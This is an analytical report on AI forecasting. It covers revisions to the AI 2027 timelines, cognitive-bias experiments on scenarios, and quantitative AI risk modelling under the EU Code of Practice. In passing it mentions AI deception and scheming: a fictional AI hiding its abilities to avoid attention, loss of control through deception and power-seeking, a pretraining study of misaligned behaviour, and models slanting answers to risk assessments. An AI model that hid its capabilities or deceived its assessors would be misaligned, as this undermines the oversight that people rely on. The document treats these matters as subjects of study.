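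The team had disclosed this from the start. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the first footnote on the original front page, which said that the story depicted "something like our mode" and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But a footnote can't offset the impression a title gives, and Lifland agrees that the name contributed to the confusion. On 22 November 2025 the team added a paragraph to the foreword saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their modal year, not their median.

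### How the revisions became news

At the end of December 2025 the team released a new model with later dates, which the press reported as a change of mind. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine *Inc* wrote that an expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists problems with this coverage. Some articles implied that the team had once been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the story came out and December 2030 in January 2026, a move of about two and a half years. Counting from the 2027 in the title makes it look closer to four. Several articles also attributed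 to Kokotajlo results that the new model's website had calculated with Lifland's settings. The team admits that it had not made its old medians or its new mode easy to find. According to a comment on the version posted to a discussion forum, the team wrote to every publication. Only one replied, and it denied having made a mistake.

These are the two men's median dates for AGI over a longer period, which put the delay in context. They define AGI as AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

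| When they gave it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Over these five years, Lifland's date moved about 25 years earlier, while Kokotajlo's moved one or two years later. The headlines covered only the last change, which was a delay. Lifland later said in the AXRP interview that his true dates might be slightly earlier than his official ones, because of the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the rapid growth in revenue from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Even after the delay, Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

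### Grading the first year

In early 2026 the team graded the story's predictions for 2025. For each prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the story, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the story's pace.

The results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The predicted company valuation of $500 billion came in October instead of June. The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research got a low grade, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate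 of how large the speedup already was in early 2025, before the story began.

Two choices had a large effect on the result. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. This gave between 58% and 66%, whereas the median of the 15 separate predictions was 84%. Averaging by category is defensible, since computing power is a weaker measure of what AI systems can do, but it accounts for most of the reported shortfall. The other choice was which forecast to use for time horizons. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the actual model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph that the team had published.

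The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) repeated the exercise in August 2026 and found that events were moving at about 70–90% of the story's speed. In the story, takeoff begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. Dividing these figures by the actual pace gives the number of months after April 2025 at which takeoff would begin and end if that pace held.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
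|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% (first grading) | December 2027 | June 2029 |

These dates assume the pace stays constant, which the team doesn't expect because it thinks spending on computing and the hiring of researchers can't keep growing so fast. When it allowed for this in the first grading, the predicted takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

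The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they were assessing their own predictions, and some were easy. They acknowledge that their description of how companies train a model to follow a written list of rules was already true when they published it. They also record wrong predictions, such as that the leading company would be 3–9 months ahead of its rivals. They put the actual lead at 0–2 months.

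### Why a good start says little about the ending

The early chapters of AI 2027 can come roughly true without giving readers much reason to believe the last one, because people who reject the ending mostly expected much the same from 2025. A person who thinks AI will spread slowly, like electricity, could also have predicted better coding agents, bigger data centres and rising revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that Lifland and Mechanize, the company that criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree by years about human-level AI, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

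As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives the story's general course a 20% chance of being right, and thinks a year like 2025 had a 60% chance of happening if the story is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. After seeing 2025, the reader should raise the 20% to about 27%. Raising it to 80% would require the year to be 16 times as likely under the story as under its rivals, and nothing in the 2025 predictions was that distinctive.

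The parts that set the story apart come later. They concern whether automating programming speeds up research enough to produce superintelligence within a year, whether the systems turn out to be misaligned, and what the people in charge do about it. Even if every prediction for 2025 had been correct, that would have been almost no evidence on these three questions. Lifland's own median for the time from automated programming to superintelligence is now two years, and he gives a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten. The team guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with much confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

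### From prediction to recommendation

The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes what the team wants to happen. America and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each country can destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, according to the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

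*Plan A* is part recommendation and part forecast. It doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it predicts what would follow if they did. Adoption and success need separate probabilities. If the deal had a 5% chance of being signed and a 60% chance of working once signed, the whole story would have a 3% chance of coming true. A critic could cite the 3% to call the story far-fetched, but a government deciding whether to sign would need to compare the 60% with the chance of a good outcome if it didn't sign.

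AI 2027 is written as a story because the AI Futures Project thinks that most AI policies fail what it calls scenario scrutiny. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method, which is to write a detailed and plausible story in which the proposed policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone has a reason to do something else. The group's own plan was for America and China to agree to a pause before either had automated its programming. Using the method, the group noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist, so it added a crash programme to develop it.

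They also try the method on legal liability for AI companies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is using a system that makes its research 50 times faster, doesn't know whether the system is aligned, and has a Chinese rival two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects its decision, since nobody may be left to sue if things go badly. They concede that liability could work well against misuse, where the courts would still exist afterwards. Whether a policy passes therefore depends on which story the tester uses. This is a more serious limitation than they suggest, because people who disagree about which futures are likely will also disagree about which policies have passed.

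The authors also warn that readers get stuck on details and can't tell from a story which parts the writer is sure about. Writing a future out in full can also make it seem likelier to the writer, an effect that psychologists have studied in experiments. The authors regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, much as a builder has to submit a blueprint to win a contract but may still lose it. Even that may be too strict for a modest policy that would help a little in many different futures, though they think such policies could benefit from the exercise too.

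One reader objected to asking whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interest, because governments often don't. The reader cited Donald Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls, and argued that a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy more than any calculation of interests. The authors had partly anticipated this objection, since they allow actors to behave irrationally if the writer gives the reason. But a writer can't foresee every whim, and a plan that needs two governments to keep an agreement for more than a decade is very vulnerable to them.

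Another reader thought that *Plan A* takes too much for granted about politics. In it, American leaders accept by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy can't be separated from rivalry with China, while most politicians today treat the two as unrelated. The same reader pointed out that *Plan A* never considers the American government taking over the AI companies, although it has legal powers that might allow this and the companies are unpopular. The omission is significant because the plan relies on many companies in many countries developing AI side by side under public scrutiny. The authors could test the plan by their own method, with a version of the story in which Washington seizes the companies the year before the deal.

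## Experiments on how stories change judgement

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how describing an event affects people's estimates of its probability, in experiments about elections, floods, diplomatic crises and cars that won't start. They found that people overestimate the probability of a story they are shown and underestimate the probability of reaching the same outcome by routes they are not shown.

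### Adding a cause

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, but the forecasters gave it an average of 0.47%, against 0.14% for the suspension alone.

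The same thing happened with oil consumption, and with a flood considered by a separate group of 245 Canadian students. The figures are geometric means, so a few very high answers affect them less than they would affect ordinary averages.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
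| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break that the first group may not have thought of. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was smaller because anyone who pictures a large fall in consumption will think of high prices anyway.

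Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman under police investigation and had students rank what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, even though adding the motive can't make the killing more likely, since he might have killed the employee for some other reason.

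Takeover stories also supply motives. Sable hides its mathematical ability so that it won't attract attention, a motive some readers may never have considered. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, a story like this should affect newcomers more than researchers who have known the motive for years.

One objection is that people misread such questions. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a bet that never mentioned probability. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green added at the beginning. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it contains a more typical share of greens, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose it.

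These experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for AI. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and acknowledge that the results don't show how common it is. The forecasters in Istanbul also answered on a nine-point scale whose lowest steps were "less than 0.01%", 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. Moving up one step from 0.1% multiplies an answer by five, so the threefold difference for Poland doesn't mean a story would turn someone's 10% into 30%. The closest evidence about AI is the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, in which naming loss of control as the cause of the disaster doubled the median answer.

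### Picturing an event

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

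In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups predicted a similar number of wins.

Some of Carroll's students also had to explain how the imagined event came about, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it. That is a little surprising, since one might expect a story to persuade mainly through its reasons. Carroll's explanation was the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event as likely when examples of it come easily to mind.

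Other psychologists found similar effects outside politics and sport. Gregory and colleagues reported in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe afterwards. Later work found that imagining a future event repeatedly can strengthen the effect. People who write scenarios professionally may therefore come to believe more strongly in the events they describe. But writing *AI 2027* can't explain why Kokotajlo expected AGI by about 2027, because he already expected it when work on the scenario began.

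Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) conclude in *Facts vs. Fears* that merely discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence indicates. They describe how leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, warned in the 1970s about the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. The public first praised the researchers for their sense of responsibility, but the debate became heated, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Hypothetical dangers sometimes turn out to be real, however, and the researchers could hardly have asked for precautions without describing what worried them.

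### Several stories at once

Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios cure overconfidence, as consultants often claim, in research he described in a 2005 book on political forecasting. According to Econlib (2006), after experts had worked through scenarios for the future of Canada, the probabilities they gave to its possible futures added up to an average of 158%. Consultants recommend the exercise because imagining several other futures in detail is supposed to make someone less sure of the one they expect.

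Probabilities for a complete set of futures that exclude one another have to add up to 100%. The experts seem to have found each future more believable as they worked through it, without lowering their estimates for the others enough to compensate. This was an exception to Tetlock's main finding that open-minded experts predict better than experts devoted to one theory. Forecasters usually benefit from seeing how many different things could happen, but this can make their estimates worse when someone describes each possibility in turn and asks how likely it is.

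An expert whose figures add up to 158% can see that something is wrong. Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total to 100% and turn a 30% into 19%, though this is a crude correction if the exercise inflated the figures for some futures more than others. A person who has read only *AI 2027* has a figure for just one scenario, so they have no total to check. The British government's scenarios don't allow this check either, because they overlap.

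### What the diagram leaves out

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the opposite error with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Others saw a version with three of the named branches removed.

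People who saw the full diagram put 19.5% of failures under the starting system, 14.4% under ignition, 5.1% under mischief and 7.8% under "all other problems". If people who saw it without the first three branches had noticed the gaps, they should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. The table shows this result and two more, all from Slovic and colleagues' later account.

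| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | "Other" in full diagram | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. When the same three branches were missing, they moved about 41% of the missing failures into "other", while the students moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as everyone else, but these figures suggest that expertise helped somewhat. There were so few mechanics, though, that the difference could be partly due to chance.

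A second study found the same pattern. People who saw a shortened diagram also thought that starting failures were less common overall. This result matters more for AI because it means that an incomplete list of causes can make the whole danger look smaller, as well as shifting attention between the causes.

Later researchers found the same error. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that people can't think of the missing causes, that they are unsure which causes belong in which branch, and that they trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. The first explanation, which is availability again, mattered most.

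AI researchers do leave some room for scenarios that nobody has described. Respondents to the 2020 survey gave answers for "other", and Carlsmith allowed for power-seeking scenarios outside his premises. But the students and mechanics also left some room, and it was far too little. The experimenters could compare their answers about cars with those of people who had seen a fuller diagram. Nobody has a fuller diagram for AI, so there is no way to check whether Carlsmith's extra point or two is enough.

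Engineers have missed routes to disaster even in systems they designed. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, and a single fire damaged all five because the cables that controlled the plant's safety systems ran close together. Someone assessing the five systems one by one would have thought it very unlikely that they would all fail.

People may also be more likely to overlook undramatic paths. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged how often Americans died from each of 41 causes. They thought murder was about as common as death from a stroke, though strokes killed about 11 times as many people. They overestimated deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from quiet ones that kill one person at a time, such as diabetes and emphysema. Two local newspapers had a similar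 bias, publishing about three times as many articles on murders as on deaths from disease. The newspapers may have caused the misjudgements, or they may have been printing what their readers already cared about.

If people judge AI in the same way, they will tend to neglect futures like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where no single event is dramatic enough to make a good headline. This extrapolates from how people judge causes of death, and a slow loss of influence is very different from diabetes. Still, by 2020 the sudden-takeover story had received far more attention than the gradual ones.

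*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when the diagram showed it as two separate branches. The same effect may have influenced the 2020 survey, which offered Christiano's two stories as separate options. If the survey had combined them into one option called "gradual takeover by many systems", respondents might have given it a lower probability than the total they gave the two.

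### When both errors happen together

The two errors partly cancel out, but not reliably. In this invented example, one detailed takeover story triples the probability a reader gives to its path, and the reader counts only a third of the probability that belongs to all the other paths. The paths are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added.

| | Sound estimate | After reading the story |
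|---|---|---|
| First case: the story's path | 2% | 6% |
| First case: all other paths | 3% | 1% |
| First case: total | 5% | 7% |
| Second case: the story's path | 2% | 6% |
| Second case: all other paths | 12% | 4% |
| Second case: total | 14% | 10% |

The reader's total is too high in the first case and too low in the second. Which error occurs depends on how much of the danger lies in paths nobody wrote down, and that is the quantity people know least about. So a critic can't show that an estimate is too high just by pointing out that its author has read many vivid stories.

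In both cases the reader gives too much weight to the story's path. It should account for 40% of their worry in the first case and 14% in the second, but it accounts for 86% and 60%. A funder who made this mistake might set roughly the right total budget but spend most of it on defences against that one path.

Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that using scenarios to judge probabilities also favours outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Readers will therefore be too easily convinced by a story in which an AI system carries out a long plan without a serious mistake, because they don't picture the many small things that could have exposed it. The same bias makes reassuring stories about a company's plan to control its AI systems too convincing, since that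 plan could also fail in many unlikely ways.

### What headlines about AI do

Many critics of catastrophe stories worry less about probabilities than about talk of extinction distracting people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

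Each participant in the main groups read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

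The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up by a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

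People remained more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating changed by 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

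This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public stop caring about present harms. It doesn't show whether talk of extinction takes up the time of legislators, journalists or funders. They can attend to only so many subjects at once, and could spend less time on biased algorithms even if they were as worried about them as before.

Campaigners complain instead that the threat of extinction doesn't move people enough. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see where they fit into the story. They say that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that a test on 1,063 people supports this. Some of the team work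 for organisations that campaign or lobby on AI, so they were looking for messages that mobilise people. Such messages don't necessarily make people's beliefs about the danger more accurate.

Neither study had people read a full takeover story. Five headlines contain almost no plot, characters or chain of causes, the features that mattered in the older experiments. In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign people to read the Sable story, a plain argument of the same length for the same conclusion, or something unrelated. They would then ask everyone for the probability of that particular path and of extinction by any path, and ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasted. Without such an experiment, claims that *AI 2027* frightened its readers into overestimating the danger, or helped them understand it better, are guesses based on research about other subjects.

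### Stories that end up in training data

Language models learn from human writing, including stories in which AI systems deceive people and take over. Some researchers worry that models learn from these stories how an AI system is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well.

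Models trained on extra documents about misaligned AI took misaligned actions more often in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Both effects weakened but persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

The models were small by 2026 standards, and the extra documents were synthetic text added by the researchers. So the experiment shows that this kind of text can influence a model, but not that publishing one more takeover story would noticeably affect a system trained on trillions of words. The large improvement from positive documents also suggests that developers could address the problem by adding such documents to the training data, without anyone having to stop writing about catastrophe.

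### Remedies that researchers have tried

Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. In the original version, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group, which cannot be larger because it is part of the first. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the share making the error was 31%. When they were instead asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, it was 25%. With both changes, it was 11%.

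The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer draws on results like these to argue more broadly that asking about frequencies instead of probabilities can make many supposed biases disappear, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Most of the errors on the health question did disappear. But this approach is harder to apply to advanced AI, because a survey of 100 men is easy to picture and it is much harder to say what a hundred AI futures would be a sample of.

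Asking for frequencies can also create new problems, because two questions that both ask for a count can get very different answers. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment on how deadly various illnesses are. When people estimated how many die out of every 100,000 who catch influenza, the average answer was 393. When they were told how many people had caught it and estimated how many of those had died, their answers worked out at 6 per 100,000. The true figure was 1. The Forecasting Research Institute found an even wider gap between answers when it asked the public about extinction in percentages and in the form "1 in X".

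Having people estimate the parts first is easier to apply to AI. Before anyone reads a takeover story, an interviewer could ask for the probability of extinction from AI by any route, then ask the person to list the routes they can think of. The first answer sets an upper limit on the story's probability. The list partly protects against the fault-tree error, since Russo and Kolzow found that people underrate missing causes mainly because those causes don't come to mind. It would still miss any route the person can't think of.

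Training can also help. In a large forecasting tournament, researchers gave some participants less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. The scenario training encouraged forecasters to look for more possible futures, question their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases, much as Tetlock's experts had done for Canada. But it also taught them to make the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Considering several alternatives is therefore more useful when forecasters have to make one future less probable in order to make another more probable.

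The researchers could measure the improvement because the tournament's questions soon resolved. For human extinction, the same methods can only remove contradictions from someone's estimates.

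## Scenarios with numbers in AI regulation and risk modelling

Companies that build the most capable AI models now have a legal reason to estimate how likely certain disasters are. The European Union's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Under the Code, a company writes scenarios of how its model could cause serious harm, works out the steps that would lead to it, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Researchers have proposed several methods for doing this, but most of their worked examples concern criminals who use AI for cyberattacks, and the methods fit AI takeover much less well.

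### What the European code asks for

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary, but a company that ignores it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

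The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to identify the systemic risks from its model, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It has to do this at least once before putting the model on the market. The Code names four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code lists deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. In principle, the Code therefore covers the alignment failures that Christiano and Carlsmith described.

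Companies divide each risk into tiers, and they also have to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The forecast may be a probability distribution and may draw on other people's forecasts and surveys. Regulators could score these forecasts within a few years.

The Code is closer to Price than to Narayanan and Kapoor on the burden of proof. Companies that sign it accept that precaution matters most where the data don't allow a complete assessment. They also accept that they will often need methods that are at least "state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code never defines state-of-the-art risk modelling and that researchers haven't agreed on a definition. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the Code,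 is a sample of the plan a company might adopt, but METR says it doesn't believe the sample is state of the art.

The disasters these laws cover can be far smaller than those in takeover scenarios. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The probability of an event that size is much easier to estimate than the probability of extinction, because smaller events of the same kind happen regularly.

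### "Low", 0.3% or something in between

AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do and state these limits in words. A typical limit is that a model must not give "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues think this phrase identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add that a dangerous ability is only the source of a risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and how well the target defends itself.

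A company has some excuse for describing the risk of alignment failure in words rather than numbers. "Low" could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, but a figure like 0.3% would suggest a precision that nobody has.

A range is a reasonable compromise because a claim like "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000" is specific enough to dispute without implying exactness. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto's team that sorts likelihoods into bands covering orders of magnitude. The method combines the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows.

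### Working backwards and forwards

Engineers have two standard ways of dividing an accident into steps. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a hospital wants to know how it might lose access to its patient records. Attackers would have to get into its network *and* the backups would have to fail. The attackers could get in by tricking an employee *or* by using a flaw in the software. If the first has a 20% chance this year and the second, independently, a 10% chance, the chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If the backups fail in a quarter of break-ins, the chance of losing access to the records is 7%.

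An event tree starts with one event and works forwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have just got into the hospital's network. An alarm stops them 80% of the time. When it doesn't, the backups work three times out of four. So 80% of break-ins do no harm, 15% disrupt the hospital for a day, and 5% stop it from using its records for weeks. The fault tree helps the hospital find its weak points, while the event tree is better for estimating losses because it gives a separate probability for each outcome. Carlsmith's six premises amount to the single branch of an event tree on which everything goes wrong.

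### Six steps from a test score to a sum of money

Murray and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, combine these trees with expert judgement. They developed their method on cyberattacks, and it has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers list types of attacker, target and attack. Their examples give 560 combinations, which they cut to a manageable set by asking which are common, which are realistic and where AI would help most. Hobbyist hackers, for instance, rarely attack well-guarded military systems.
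2. Split each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, using historical data where possible. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what AI systems can do. These are usually benchmarks, such as a set of hacking exercises ranked by difficulty.
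5. Ask experts how each level of ability would change each quantity. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malicious software if it had an AI model that could just manage a particular exercise.
6. Combine the answers by simulation to get a range for the total yearly harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how the arithmetic works. Criminals make 20 attempts a year to extort money from large companies. Each attempt has a 0.5 chance of getting into the network, then a 0.2 chance of reaching the important files, then a 0.1 chance of locking the files before anyone notices. Each success costs the victim $50 million. Suppose that AI raises the chance of the last step from 0.1 to 0.3 and changes nothing else.

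| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $30 million |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 18% | 46% |
| Chance of losing $100 million or more in a year | 1.7% | 12% |

AI adds $20 million a year to the expected loss, which triples it. The chance of losing at least $100 million in a year becomes seven times as high, because a loss that large needs at least two successful attempts. The last two rows assume that the attempts are independent. A regulator worried about very bad years would see a much bigger change than one who looked only at the average.

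The new figure of 0.3 would itself be uncertain. If experts thought 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 were equally likely, the expected loss would still be $30 million, but the true figure could be $10 million or $50 million. In the sixth step, a computer therefore draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from the same expert, which avoids the mixing of different people's answers that weakened Bates's simulation.

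### How good are the inputs?

The fifth step is the hardest to get right. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity, and few people do. They make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them. Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the AI Impacts surveys suggest that the wording of the questions could change the answers considerably, and any error in the answers directly affects the final figure.

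Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by secretly changing three of the twelve baseline probabilities he had to check, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and a subject with plenty of data. His ability to spot planted mistakes also doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

To save time, the researchers also had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates based on two separate hacking benchmarks never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, and on one risk model the simulated experts rated AI systems that had mastered the hacking exercises as much less useful to criminals than the human experts did. Jackson and colleagues see a further problem in using AI to help assess AI. More capable models might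 detect the purpose of the questions and slant their answers.

Some numerical predictions can be checked against what happens. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten, and the recorded damage hardly changes, the modellers know to look for a mistake. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI systems get near-perfect scores on a benchmark called BountyBench, there will be a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that both lock and steal data. They think security companies should be able to see the change. If the rise didn't come, that would be evidence against the part of the model that links benchmark scores to the number of attacks, though defenders might also have improved.

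### Starting from the threshold

A regulator may care less about the expected loss than about whether the risk has passed a fixed limit. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Jackson and colleagues describe a method designed for such limits. It comes from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which some of them co-wrote, and uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes.

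Suppose a regulator will order an audit if the chance of cyberattacks costing over $1 billion in a year is above 5%. In an invented network of causes, that chance depends on whether criminals have an AI model that can do the hardest steps of an attack and whether companies have strengthened their defences.

| Capable AI model? | Strong defences? | Chance of a $1 billion year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 20% |
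| Yes | Yes | 4% |
| No | No | 2% |
| No | Yes | 1% |

At first the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is capable and, independently, a 60% chance that defences are strong. Weighting the four rows accordingly gives 4.1%, which is under the limit. Then a test shows that the model is capable. Only the first two rows now apply, and the estimate rises to 10.4%, so the regulator orders the audit. If companies could prove that their defences were strong, the estimate would fall to 4%. The regulator can use the network to see which evidence would change the decision, and the network includes defences from the start.

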